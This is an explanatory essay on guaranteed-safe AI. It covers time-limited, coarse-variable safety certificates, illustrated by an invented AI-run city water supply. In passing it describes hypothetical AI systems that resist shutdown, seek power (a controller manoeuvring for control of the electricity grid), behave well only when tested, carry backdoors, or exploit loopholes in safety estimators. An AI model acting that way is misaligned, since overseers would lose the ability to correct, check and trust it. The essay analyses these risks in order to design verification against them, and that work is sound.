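# Limiting verified AI safety guarantees to a fixed time horizon and coarse variables

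## What a verified safety guarantee says and how it can be narrowed

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of designs in which an AI system may act on the world only after a separate program has proved that the effects will be acceptable. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named and defined this family in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The proof always refers to a mathematical model of the world, and every model leaves things out. One proposal is therefore to certify only what happens to a short list of large-scale quantities up to a fixed date. The AI's influence on other quantities, or on any quantity after that date, has no proven bound. There is disagreement about whether such a guarantee is good enough for powerful systems.

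Proof is appealing because testing is weak. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day. They compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists "guaranteed safety by design" among its research areas but warns that sound models of how an AI affects its surroundings remain hard to build.

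### The three components

Besides the AI, a guaranteed-safe system has three parts. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs may change the world. The *safety specification* is a formal statement of which effects, or probabilities of effects, are acceptable. The *verifier* is a procedure that checks the AI's policy (its rule for choosing actions) against the specification, relative to the world model. If the check succeeds, it produces a *certificate*, a proof or bound that other people can check. The AI can remain a black box because the design doesn't depend on how it was trained.

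In an appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues put this formally. Let S be the possible states of the world, A the actions open to the AI and O the observations it can receive. Write Δ(X) for the probability distributions over a set X, and 𝒫(X) for the subsets of X. The definition then has four items:

- A policy `π : (O × A)* × O → Δ(A)` takes the whole history of observations and actions, ending with the latest observation, and returns a probability distribution over the next action.
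- A world model `m : S × A → 𝒫(Δ(O × S))` takes a state and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state.
- A specification `ψ(π, m)` gives each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1.
- A verifier `V(π, m)` computes or estimates that number. Its output is a set of values, for instance an interval known to contain the right one.

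The system counts as guaranteed safe if the verifier's output lies inside a permissible set, for instance everything from 0.999 upwards.

The world model returns many probability distributions, whereas an ordinary probabilistic model returns one. This is how the framework handles Knightian uncertainty, which people cannot honestly express as a single probability. For example, an engineer may be sure that a heatwave raises water use but have no defensible figure for the chance that water use doubles. The model can then include a range of probabilities, and the verifier has to check the policy against all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this treatment for human behaviour in particular, because a model that predicted people accurately would itself amount to a general AI.

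Everything the verifier proves is relative to the world model. If the model is wrong, the real system may fail even though the proof is valid. A 2026 post from the University of York distinguishes a model's predictive power from its adequacy for safety assurance. Adequacy also depends on whether the model represents the assumptions and operating limits behind a safety claim. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a British research programme, Ammann expects that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust will rest more on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which humans will have to audit.

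The four items leave designers to choose how far into the future a specification extends and how much of the state it covers. A narrower specification leaves less for the world model to cover. Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover all potential future effects *relevant to the safety specification*, and they say explicitly that it need not be a complete model of the world.

### A city's water supply

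Suppose an AI runs a city's water supply, controlling the pumps, valves and chlorine dosing. The city hands over control only if the verifier certifies that the pressure in the mains, the level of the reservoir and the concentration of chlorine will very probably stay within safe ranges for the next 30 days. On day 31 the AI needs a new certificate, or a simpler backup controller takes over.

The specification and the world model also both omit the underground aquifer that supplies the city's wells, wear on the pipes, and the habits of the residents. Pipe wear can depend on how hard and how often the pumps start. Residents may learn to use more water, or to distrust their tap water, depending on how the system treats them. The model includes demand as a range of possible daily figures, but it does not link the AI's behaviour to the habits behind those figures.

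The example is invented, but the field has discussed similar ones. Dalrymple (2023), in *A list of core AI safety problems*, named "supplying clean water" as a typical bounded task for a contained AI, and Ammann lists water and wastewater operations among the possible uses of certified control. Ammann wrote the thesis for *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme is unlikely to demonstrate such a use soon, because it has dropped a planned funding call for physical infrastructure and turned its applied work towards cybersecurity. ARIA's reason was that AI had advanced faster than it expected.

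### The restricted guarantee as a formula

The water certificate is a *restricted guarantee*, which covers only certain large-scale quantities (the *macro variables*) and only up to a *horizon* H. It has this form:

**For every m in M: Pr( h(sₜ) ∉ Y for at least one t in {0, 1, …, H} ) ≤ δ**

The guarantee is that, whichever candidate model is true, the probability that the macro variables leave the safe region at any step up to the horizon is at most δ.

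| Symbol | Meaning | In the water example |
|---|---|---|
| M | The set of candidate models | Every pattern of demand, rainfall and equipment failure that the engineers allow for |
| sₜ | The state of the modelled world at step t | Tank levels, flows, pump settings, weather and so on, at hour t |
| h | The function that reads the macro variables off the state, y = h(s) | It returns pressure, reservoir level and chlorine |
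| Y | The safe region for y | The permitted range of each |
| H | The horizon | 30 days, or 720 steps of an hour |
| δ | The largest acceptable probability of failure | A figure the city has to choose |

The probability depends on the policy π, even though π does not appear in the formula, because the policy chooses the actions that move the state from one step to the next. The probability also depends on the starting state. *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023), which contains the definition of probabilistic safety that this one is modeled on, takes the worst case over a set of possible starting states. This approach suits a utility whose gauges are slightly inaccurate.

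The formula fits the general definition. The world model there returns a set of distributions at each step, and choosing one distribution from the set each time gives an ordinary probabilistic model. M is the collection of all models that can be produced this way. Let ψ be the lowest probability, across M, of staying safe for the whole period. The permissible set is then the interval from 1 − δ to 1.

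The words "for at least one t" make the bound cover the whole run, which is stricter than bounding each step separately. *Quantifying Trade-Offs Between Stability and Goal-Obfuscation* (2026) uses the per-step version, defining finite-horizon safety as a probability of at least 1 − ε of being in the safe set at each time from 0 to H. The difference can be large. With a 1% chance of unsafe water on each of 30 days, the chance of at least one unsafe day is about 26% if the days are independent, and 30% if there is never more than one unsafe day in the month. A resident who wants to know whether the water will be safe all month needs the figure for the whole run.

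H sets how long the certificate lasts, and h separately sets which variables it covers. A utility could certify the reservoir level alone for ten years, or issue a one-day certificate for every quantity it has a sensor for. If chlorine fails on day 45, the certificate does not cover the failure, because it comes after the horizon, even though chlorine is a listed variable. If the aquifer drops by half on day 20, well before the horizon, the certificate does not cover that either, because h does not return the aquifer level. Extending the certificate to a year would cover the chlorine failure but still place no limit on the aquifer, and adding the aquifer to the list would still leave day 45 uncovered.

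A 60-day certificate implies a 30-day certificate at the same δ, because a run that fails within 30 days has also failed within 60. Similarly, a certificate on four variables implies one on any three of them. The reverse implications do not hold, and extending a certificate's duration does not make it cover a missing variable.

Still, the two choices affect each other through the world model. Leaving pipe wear out of the specification does not by itself justify leaving it out of the model. If worn pipes could burst and lower the mains pressure within 30 days, the model has to represent wear or allow for its effects in the set M. Over ten years, the aquifer would also matter, since empty wells eventually mean an empty reservoir. A short horizon makes it easier to defend a model that ignores slow processes, because they have less time to affect the listed variables, even though they continue.

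### Up to a date, or for ever

Proving that a reservoir will stay above its minimum level for the next 30 days takes different mathematics from proving that it will never fall below that level, although the second claim looks like just a stronger version of the first.

In computer science, both belong to a class called safety properties, which Alpern and Schneider defined precisely in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (1986; journal version 1987). They treat one execution of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of such sequences. A safety property rules out some "bad thing" that, if it happens, happens after finitely many steps and cannot be undone by anything that follows. For example, once the reservoir has fallen below its minimum, later rainfall cannot change the fact that it fell. *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (1999) uses the term "bad prefix"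 for a finite history that already guarantees a violation, and gives the example of the sequences that consist only of 0s or only of 1s. These could describe a valve that must stay in its starting position forever, where the first switch between 0 and 1 is an observable violation.

The contrast is with liveness properties, which require some "good thing" to happen eventually. "The reservoir will be full again some day" is one. No finite record can refute it, because the refill might always come tomorrow. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property that a certain standard type of automaton can express is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property, so the two classes between them cover a great deal. A deadline moves a claim from one class to the other: "the reservoir will be full again within 30 days" is a safety property, since day 30 either finds it full at some point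 or does not. (In the AI literature the word is looser. Dalrymple and colleagues say that by "safety" they mean the most important specifications of correct behaviour, whatever their logical type.)

Every violation of a safety property occurs within some finite time, but no single time limit may be long enough to catch every possible violation. If a property covers only 30 days, the record up to day 30 is enough to tell whether the system met it. If a property requires that something never happen, a record can reveal a violation, but no record is long enough to prove there will never be one, so confidence in the property has to come from an argument about the system's dynamics.

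For a fixed horizon, the probability of failure can be calculated backwards from the last step. Laurenti and Lahijanian describe this method for a model with a single known distribution of random disturbances. At the last step, H, the probability of failure is 1 in every unsafe state and 0 in every safe one. One step earlier, it is still 1 in the unsafe states, and in each safe state it is the average of the values at the states that might come next. Repeating this down to step 0 gives the exact probability of leaving the safe region during the run. A continuous state would require computing infinitely many averages, so practical verifiers replace the exact values with simpler ones that err on the side of overstating the risk.

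The calculation starts from the last step, so without one it has no place to begin, and the answer can change completely. Laurenti and Lahijanian give an example of a quantity that starts within 0.25 of zero and receives a random push at each step, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 0.1. They certify a probability of at least 0.8275 that the quantity stays in the safe region, between −1 and 1, for ten steps. Over an unlimited number of steps, the probability is zero, because a bell curve has no largest possible push, and eventually one large push or a run of smaller ones will move the quantity out of the region.

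Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, proved a condition for staying safe for ever that applies to systems with continuous dynamics, a closed and bounded safe set, and random disturbances of limited size. Such a system has a positive probability of staying safe for ever, from at least one starting state, if and only if the safe set contains a robust *invariant*, a smaller set of states that the system never leaves once inside, whatever disturbances occur. Without an invariant, every state has some sequence of disturbances that leads out of the safe set. That sequence, or one close to it, has a real chance of occurring, so over unlimited time the system will eventually leave the safe set.

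Wu and colleagues turn the theorem into a procedure. They compute an invariant inside the safe set, then certify that the system will probably reach it within a finite number of steps and stay safe on the way. Once the system enters the invariant, it stays there and so remains safe. The method requires the dynamics and the full range of possible disturbances, but otherwise needs only samples of the disturbances, so the guarantee holds with a stated statistical confidence. They also explain that existing sample-based guarantees don't simply extend to an unlimited time horizon, because they cover only finitely many constraints and permanent safety requires covering every future time at once.

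For the reservoir, an invariant might be a range of water levels within which the pumps can keep it under any combination of demand and drought in the model. Whether such a range exists depends on the wells, and therefore on the aquifer, which the 30-day model omits.

### Why no proof can follow every effect

An open-ended guarantee is at least conceivable for a reservoir but not for everything the AI affects, which is why people restrict certificates.

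Any output disturbs small details of the world. If the AI starts a pump an hour early, it warms a little air, shifts the load on the electricity grid and may wake a neighbour, who then leaves earlier and meets different people. In many systems such disturbances grow. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz found in the early 1960s that small changes in starting conditions produced drastically different long-term forecasts. *The Butterfly Effect in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2023) recounts this discovery and the idea's spread into engineering, biology and the social sciences. A proof about the eventual outcome would have to trace every consequence or else allow for every possibility. In the second case the bound is *vacuous*, meaning that it is true but too weak to be informative.

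In the discussion under Dalrymple's list, one commenter objects that an AI can't accomplish anything without doing many things that have butterfly effects, so a safety rule must allow those while still preventing harmful influence. A rule against changing the distant future at all would forbid the AI from starting a pump even once.

Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that chaotic dynamics may make an accurate world model impossible even in principle. Their first answer is that a model can include its own uncertainty and the verifier can account for it, so that the strength of the guarantee reflects the model's reliability. This is right, and it protects against false confidence, but it does not produce a useful bound when the uncertainty is total. For example, a set of models that fully reflected the uncertainty about the detailed state of a city in fifty years would rule out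 almost nothing.

The remaining way to narrow the guarantee is to ask about less detail. As a precedent, *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) proposes measuring how much difference an AI makes to the world by describing the world with a large number of coarse variables and comparing the AI's expected effects on those. Comparing fully detailed worlds would be useless for this, because each such world either contains the AI or does not, and so has probability zero on one side of the comparison. If a coarse variable is too chaotic for the AI to predict, its probabilities are about the same with the AI as without it, so the measure largely excludes butterfly effects.

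A restricted guarantee uses the coarse description differently from Armstrong and Levinstein, who wanted a great many variables ("twenty billion questions") so that an AI could hardly make a sweeping change without affecting some of them. The water certificate has three variables. It can bound the probability that the chlorine level becomes unsafe before day 30, but it doesn't limit what the same pumping schedule does to the aquifer in that time.

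## The case for certifying only near-term effects on modelled variables

The fullest defence of the restriction is in a design by David Dalrymple ("davidad"), who directed ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme before Ammann. Dalrymple wants people to be able to use AI systems far more capable than themselves without trusting them. Such a system would work inside a sealed computing environment and output plans or small controllers. People would release only those that do a bounded job over a finite period and come with a proof of safety. The system itself could be as powerful as its builders liked. Dalrymple has described the design as more of a research agenda than an engineering plan, and once put its chance of working in time at about 30%.

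The specification in this design rules out catastrophes and covers a few jobs such as supplying clean water. It does not try to capture human values, which are hard to write down and easy to get disastrously wrong. Preventing catastrophes would give people time to work on specifying those values. "No catastrophe" is still difficult to define formally, but Dalrymple expects most of the difficulty to lie in connecting everyday concepts with the physical mechanisms that an AI could act on. For "the water is safe to drink", those mechanisms include chlorine chemistry and the growth of bacteria, which scientists can already model.

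### A timer in place of a button

An AI with a goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. Dalrymple would replace the off switch with a timer that shuts the system down at a set time whatever happens, and the system's job would end before then. An AI whose job is to keep the water safe until day 30 loses nothing by being off on day 31. The shutdowns also give people a regular opportunity to change course, as long as the specification was good enough to leave most of them physically and mentally intact.

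The timer may be one of the easier parts to build. Dalrymple and colleagues list provably time-limited, or "mortal", AI hardware among the tasks that need no complex specification or world model and could be useful soon.

A short horizon also weakens the incentive to seek power. Many AI safety researchers expect capable systems to acquire money, computing power or influence because these help with nearly any goal. Acquiring them usually requires a sacrifice first, however, and Dalrymple argues that a time limit means the system must recoup it quickly. Suppose a water controller could spend ten days manoeuvring for control of the regional electricity grid, losing one point of performance on each of those days and gaining 0.2 points every day afterwards. Over the first 30 days it would lose 10 points and gain 4, so a controller scored only on that period would leave the grid alone. The plan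 would break even on day 60 and be 61 points ahead after a year.

The argument has two weak points. First, a very capable system might find a way to gain power and benefit from it within a week. Second, the arithmetic applies only if the system's goals also end on day 30. A hardware timer doesn't limit goals that training may have left in the system to that period, and a system with goals for day 400 could use its month to prepare for them. Dalrymple does, however, combine the timer with capped scores, penalties for diverging from the status quo, and the proof.

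### Certify, run, certify again

Dalrymple and colleagues apply the same idea to deployment. An operator could deploy an AI for a set period, rather than certifying it once and letting it run indefinitely. When the period ends, the AI continues only if the verifier certifies it again. If verification fails, operations shut down or move to a safe mode. Dalrymple and colleagues claim that shorter periods make the guarantees more reliable and verification more tractable.

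Certifying a shorter period makes the guarantee more reliable because it relies on each version of the world model for less time. Dalrymple and colleagues think people should assume that conditions will drift from those a system was built for, because powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations. Under monthly certification, the engineers can start each new proof from fresh gauge readings and add any new pattern of demand to the candidate models. A ten-year certificate would have to allow for all of those patterns from the start.

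A shorter horizon makes verification easier because there are fewer steps to check. With hourly steps, the backward calculation of failure probability takes 720 rounds for a 30-day certificate and about 87,600 for a ten-year one. Practical verifiers overstate risk, and this overstatement also has fewer rounds to build up.

The operator can discover that the model is wrong before the period ends. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring the system while it runs and disabling it if observations conflict with the model. They add that a trustworthy backup has to be ready, because simply switching off a safety-critical system, such as the controller of a car in traffic, may be dangerous. In their self-driving example, the backup meets a smaller core specification and relies on weaker assumptions about its surroundings. A waterworks might fall back on fixed chlorine doses and a simple rule for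 the pumps, which would waste electricity but keep the water drinkable.

Risk still accumulates when certificates are renewed. Twelve monthly certificates, each allowing a 1% chance of failure, together allow almost 12% over the year. The AI could also satisfy every requirement for 30 days but end the period with the reservoir barely above its minimum during a drought, unless the specification includes a terminal condition on the state it hands over. The scheme works best where a bad month is recoverable and the backup can handle the situation it takes over.

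### Whether anyone can model a chaotic world

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too chaotic to model, and the replies suggest different kinds of guarantee.

The first reply, that a model can include its own uncertainty, gives a useful number only while that uncertainty is moderate. Their own example has a finite horizon of n steps. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This reply favours a restricted guarantee, because a short horizon and coarse variables both help keep the uncertainty down.

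Dalrymple and colleagues next reply that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that makes complicated plans and carries them out with high reliability. If the world is predictable enough for that, they argue, then it must be possible to build a sufficiently accurate world model. This argument supports a longer guarantee. If an AI could reliably carry out a ten-year scheme to take over a utility, the relevant parts of the utility would have to be predictable over ten years, so there would be no reason in principle to stop certifying after a month.

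However, the inference suggests only that an adequate model can exist, not that people can write one down, audit it and prove things with it. A planner can also succeed by correcting its course as events unfold. A chess grandmaster reliably beats a novice without knowing in advance what moves either of them will make. An onlooker can predict the result from experience, but deriving it from the rules of chess and a model of the two players would be far harder. The reply also covers only harm that someone is trying to cause. Heavy pumping can ruin an aquifer as a side effect, without anyone needing a reliable plan to ruin it.

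Finally, Dalrymple and colleagues say that the objection would count against every approach to AI safety, because every approach rests on beliefs about the real world that could be false. A world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. If nobody can model the world well enough to ensure that an AI meets some specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it by other means. This is a fair defence of modelling, but it doesn't favour any particular horizon. A claim about three variables for 30 days needs far fewer assumptions than a claim about a whole city for ever. A supporter of the restriction can therefore accept the reply and still certify only as far as the assumptions are defensible.

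### What a sound certificate rules out

If the world model is sound, meaning it allows for everything the real system might do, the certificate rules out, except with probability δ, every violation that would show up in the macro variables before the horizon. For the waterworks, that covers contaminated water, dry taps and an empty reservoir, whether the cause is a software fault, a heatwave or a deliberate strategy by the AI.

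The guarantee covers every starting state in the model. Dalrymple's original thesis for the ARIA programme contrasts this with the usual ways of checking AI systems. An evaluation uses a finite set of questions, and red-teaming, in which skilled people try to provoke bad behaviour, depends on what those people think of trying. Dalrymple wants a probabilistic guarantee that holds across an infinite family of plausible initial conditions. A tester might try a hundred combinations of reservoir level, weather and demand, but the proof must also cover every combination in between.

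The guarantee also holds whatever the AI's motives are, because the verifier checks what the policy does. Testing works poorly on a system that can recognise a test and behave well until it is over, or on one with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues note that backdoors can be cryptographically hard to detect. A proof covering every modelled input must also cover the trigger. If the trigger would make the controller overdose the chlorine, there is no valid proof that the controller is safe on all inputs, so it cannot be certified.

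People do not have to trust whatever found the proof either. Finding a proof may take an enormous search, but Dalrymple and colleagues say a few hundred lines of human-written code can check it. People must still examine the specification, but a restricted one is relatively short. A city council could debate three permitted ranges and an end date. Dalrymple sees another advantage in having people audit the specification beforehand. If the AI instead searched for plans that people approve of, it would tend to find plans that fool them.

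A bound that is too loose prevents deployment. One reader told Dalrymple that a realistic model has too many states to check, so any verifier must group them and lose precision. Dalrymple replied that a coarse bound can still be sound, and gave interval abstractions as an example. In these, the verifier groups a continuum of states into a finite number of cells. For each action, it computes a range for the probability of moving from one cell to another, wide enough to cover every state in the starting cell.

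Suppose that the verifier groups reservoir levels into broad bands and can show only that the daily chance of falling below the minimum is between 0 and 0.2%. To be safe, it has to assume 0.2% every day, or about 5.8% over 30 days. If the true 30-day figure is 0.5% and the city has set a limit of 1%, the verifier rejects a controller that was good enough, and the old controller stays in charge. The city loses the savings it hoped for, but nobody drinks bad water. Dalrymple calls this kind of failure a flop rather than a "foom", slang for an AI running out of control.

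This is an advantage over methods whose errors can go either way, but only if people respect the refusal. A utility that has paid for an AI will be tempted to raise the limit or remove a variable from the list if the verifier keeps rejecting the AI. A refusal is also more harmful at renewal than before the first deployment, because by then the city depends on the AI and the operators may not have run the backup for a year.

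### Bounding harm one action at a time

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking each action just before the AI takes it. A guardrail estimates an upper bound on the probability that the action will cause harm, and blocks the action if the bound exceeds a threshold. The world model is a collection of rival theories that the system weighs as data comes in.

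They explain the idea with a committee of wise people, each holding a theory that fits the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging their predictions is dangerous because the correct member may be in the minority. Following whoever predicts the most harm is safe, but it can prevent any action if some members' theories are far-fetched. The compromise is to use the most pessimistic prediction among the theories that remain plausible.

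To decide which theories are plausible, rank them by their current probability. A theory stays in the cautious set if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Bengio and colleagues then prove the following:

**Pr(harm | action, true theory) ≤ the highest Pr(harm | action, theory) in the cautious set**

The inequality holds at every time step and for every action at once, with whatever confidence the designer chooses, provided that α is small enough. For 80% confidence, α must be less than 0.2 times the probability that the true theory had at the start. Suppose that the waterworks AI proposes raising the pressure overnight, and that the engineers began with four equally likely theories about the pipes. The true theory therefore started at 0.25, and α has to be below 0.05. With α = 0.04 and some invented data, the position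 might be this:

| Theory | Current probability | Predicted chance of a burst main | In the cautious set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pipes are sound | 0.60 | 0.1% | Yes |
| Some joints are weak | 0.30 | 1% | Yes |
| One main is corroded | 0.08 | 20% | Yes |
| The pressure sensor is faulty | 0.02 | 30% | No |

The weighted average risk is about 2.6%, but the guardrail uses 20%. Asking for 99% confidence would loosen the bound to 30%, because it requires α below 0.0025, which brings the faulty sensor into the set. Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result, that enough independent samples from one fixed distribution eventually identify the true theory. But an AI that learns and changes its behaviour does not generate such data.

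The guardrails were tested in a simulated game with ten levers. The player prefers levers with higher payoffs, but a payoff above a certain level causes an explosion and ends the game. Each of the 10,000 games lasted at most 25 pulls. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked very little and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that averages the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The results were consistent with the theorem, but they give little reason to think that the cautious bound is yet a better practical tool than the average.

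Even a guardrail with access to the true theory had a high rate of explosions when it allowed a 10% risk per pull. If every pull carried that risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 pulls would be about 93%. To keep the total risk for 720 hourly decisions below 1% by limiting each decision separately, the waterworks would have to cap the risk of each one at about 0.0014%.

Checking each action separately still requires a choice of horizon, because the definition of harm includes one. The theories need to predict only an hour ahead if harm means "a main bursts within the hour", but decades ahead if it means "somebody eventually falls ill because of this decision". The mathematics works with either definition, but the second brings back the modelling problem that the restriction avoids.

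A big advantage of the proposal is that nobody has to write a formal safety constraint. The developers need a source of data about harm, and the system can remain uncertain about what the data mean. But the true theory has to be among the candidates, and a neural network would probably have to estimate the probabilities. The network could understate a risk as easily as overstate it, whereas a sound verifier errs only towards caution. Bengio and colleagues say it is an open problem how to ensure that the agent proposing the actions has not learned to find loopholes in the estimator.

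### Where verification is in use

ARIA set out to demonstrate the approach on physical systems. Dalrymple's original thesis describes a "gatekeeper", an AI that would model the task-relevant aspects of the world and allow another AI to act only within proven limits. The programme aimed to show a gatekeeper working in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid or managing a supply chain, where full deployment could be worth billions of pounds. Dalrymple hoped that success would help persuade the main developers and governments to use superhuman AI only inside such systems.

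The team turned away from that plan in November 2025. In an interview published as ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said the team had cancelled its main machine-learning award shortly before applications closed, because a dedicated team would have been developing skills that general models were about to acquire anyway. Under Ammann's thesis of May 2026, the £18 million earmarked for that work goes to mathematical and software tools instead. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely, and aims instead to make society more resilient.

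The programme plans to turn to physical systems after cybersecurity, as the tools mature. Ammann describes a possible later application in which the combined behaviour of a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller is certified. This is close to the arrangement that Dalrymple and colleagues recommended. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann leaves open whether there will be another call for applications before then. The nearer-term plans do include water systems, but as something to protect. According to ARIA, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids and waterworks now use in place of dedicated wires.

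Software verification is advancing quickly. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* that Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. ARIA's 2026 cybersecurity call funds Keystone (*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, 2026). Keystone's researchers are building software that serves language models to many customers at once, with machine-checked proofs of correctness. One fault they worry about is a failure to isolate customers who share a chip. The call's premise is that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI", the same reasoning that justifies using a small checker to approve proofs from an untrusted system.

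Specialists are interested in formal verification but do not treat it as a complete answer. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks it ninth in importance and predicts that it will secure substantial portions of vulnerable components without eliminating all risks. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) invites the public to vote on statements about a study of whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure that AI runs on.

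These projects are good evidence that AI can produce proofs on a scale that human experts never managed, but much weaker evidence for the restricted guarantee. Software follows rules that people wrote, so most of the world model already exists, and a proof that a program never reads forbidden memory needs no end date. Nobody wrote the rules for how an aquifer or a city's residents behave. Even for software, the model can leave out something that matters. Ammann cites a DARPA programme in which verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into other formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the underlying hardware.

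## The case for guarantees with no end date

A 30-day certificate can be valid even though the city is certain to run short of water on day 31. Suppose the reservoir holds 50 million litres and the safe minimum is 20 million. In a long hot spell, the city uses 12 million litres a day and the wells can supply only 11 million. The level falls by a million litres a day and stands at exactly 20 million on day 30, so the controller has met its specification. On day 31 the level drops below the minimum. A ban on watering gardens would have prevented this, but if a ban takes a week to reduce demand, the city had to impose it by around day 24.

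A system can make harm unavoidable before the time horizon H ends, even if the harm itself occurs later. Supporters of open-ended guarantees therefore conclude that a certificate should either hold forever or restrict the state in which the system leaves the world at H.

### For all time or for a while

In the discussion under *A list of core AI safety problems*, a commenter asked Dalrymple whether the absence of catastrophe was meant to last forever or only for a fixed time, such as ten years. The commenter saw problems with both options.

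If a guarantee has no end date, the AI has to judge futures that look nothing like the present. The commenter imagined self-replicating machines that have taken the whole world apart, recorded its original state in detail, and fed the records into some complicated calculation. Whether that is a catastrophe depends on the moral value of the calculation, which nobody knows how to specify. Banning all such futures might sacrifice a great deal of value, while permitting them would allow many catastrophes.

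If the guarantee is temporary, an unfriendly AI can wait until the protection ends. To prevent this, a commenter proposed that the protective AI block any powerful AI that human experts had not approved, with a cryptographic signature as proof of approval. Dalrymple replied that the guarantee is indeed meant to be temporary.

The commenter's first worry is more about vague concepts than about time. The statement "The reservoir holds at least 20 million litres" will still mean the same in a thousand years, so an open-ended guarantee can make sense for a physical quantity even if nobody can define "no catastrophe" for the distant future.

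The second worry applies to any end date, and Dalrymple's shutdown timer makes it more pressing. Nothing after the timer expires counts towards the system's score, so the system has no incentive to leave things in good order. A condition on the state at the deadline, such as the reservoir level on day 30, would create that incentive. It wouldn't give the system a reason to resist being switched off, because it doesn't depend on anything that happens after the deadline. The signature scheme can work similarly, since its protection can safely end if no unapproved AI is waiting at that point.

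### How a finite proof covers unlimited time

A proof can cover every future step by establishing something about a single step that applies again and again. The standard tool is an inductive invariant, a set of states that the system provably never leaves. Let I be the proposed set, π(s) the controller's action in state s, and D the set of disturbances that the model allows. Write f(s, π(s), d) for the state that follows s when the disturbance is d. The verifier checks three conditions:

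**Every starting state is in I.**

**Every state in I is safe.**

**If s is in I, then f(s, π(s), d) is in I for every d in D.**

The system is in I at step 0 by the first condition. It is then in I at step 1 by the third condition, at step 2 by the same condition, and so on without limit. It is therefore safe at every step by the second condition.

Suppose in a better year the wells can supply 12 million litres a day, the city uses between 8 and 12 million, and the reservoir can hold 100 million. The controller pumps 12 million litres a day when the level is below 60 million and 8 million otherwise. Let I be the set of levels from 20 to 100 million. Below 60 million, the level stays the same or rises by up to 4 million in a day. At 60 million or above, it stays the same or falls by up to 4 million. Either way it remains in I, so the calculation holds for any length of time, as long as the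 wells and the demand stay within those figures. If the wells can supply only 11 million, the third condition fails, because one day of peak demand takes the level from 20 million to 19 million.

A *barrier certificate* applies the same idea to quantities that change continuously. It is a function B of the state x that meets these conditions:

**B(x) ≤ 0 in every starting state, B(x) > 0 in every unsafe state, and dB/dt ≤ 0 along every possible path.**

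Since B starts at or below zero and never increases, the system can't reach a state where B is positive. For example, suppose the dosing system pulls the chlorine concentration c towards 1 milligram per litre, so that dc/dt = k(1 − c), where k is positive. The concentration starts between 0.8 and 1.2 and is unsafe below 0.5 or above 1.5. The function B(c) = (c − 1)² − 0.16 is a barrier certificate. It is at most −0.12 at the start and more than 0.09 in the unsafe ranges, and its rate of change, −2k(c − 1)², is never positive. The engineers can therefore show that the concentration never becomes unsafe without calculating it at any particular time.

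A suitable B is much harder to find than to check, so Ammann wants AI to search for one, and expects neural networks to serve as certificates for systems too complicated for handwritten ones. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), language models propose certificates, and an automated logic solver or the proof checker Lean verifies them. Each test problem specifies equations of motion, a set of starting states and a set of unsafe states. In one problem, a vehicle must avoid an obstacle from any starting point in a small square. Another lets its three variables take any value.

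### Making each certificate lead to the next

Operators do not usually want to fix one control rule for ever. Many chemical plants use model predictive control, in which a computer plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step, measures the result and plans again. A planner that looks only a few steps ahead may reach a state from which no acceptable plan exists. A planner that never reaches such a state has what engineers call *recursive feasibility*.

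The usual way to secure it is a terminal condition. Each plan must end in a set T of safe states where a simple backup controller b could take over indefinitely:

**s_H is in T, and if s is in T, then f(s, b(s), d) is in T for every d in D.**

Suppose that the first plan meets this condition. After one step, the planner still has the remaining H − 1 steps of that plan, and it can add one step of the backup controller at the end. The result is another H-step plan that ends in T. At least one acceptable plan therefore always exists, and the planner is free to look for a better one. (If there are disturbances, the plan has to contain rules for responding to them, because a fixed list of actions might no longer lead to T.)

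The same reasoning works for monthly certificates:

**From every state in T, some policy keeps the macro variables in Y for H steps and ends in T.**

If the first month ends in T, a certificate for the second month exists, and that month also ends in T. This condition makes monthly renewal much safer because operators know in advance that they will be able to renew, although the small risk each certificate allows still adds up.

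In the hot spell, T would be empty, because every reservoir level eventually runs out if demand stays at 12 million litres and supply at 11 million. The verifier would have to refuse the certificate on day 0, while the city still had a month to act. But engineers can't justify a choice of T without modelling the aquifer.

The city could use a weaker terminal condition that is easier to establish, such as requiring at least 50 million litres in the reservoir on day 30. This would not guarantee that a later certificate exists, but at a loss of a million litres a day it would give people another 30 days to respond. That is probably the best compromise for a system whose surroundings nobody can model for long.

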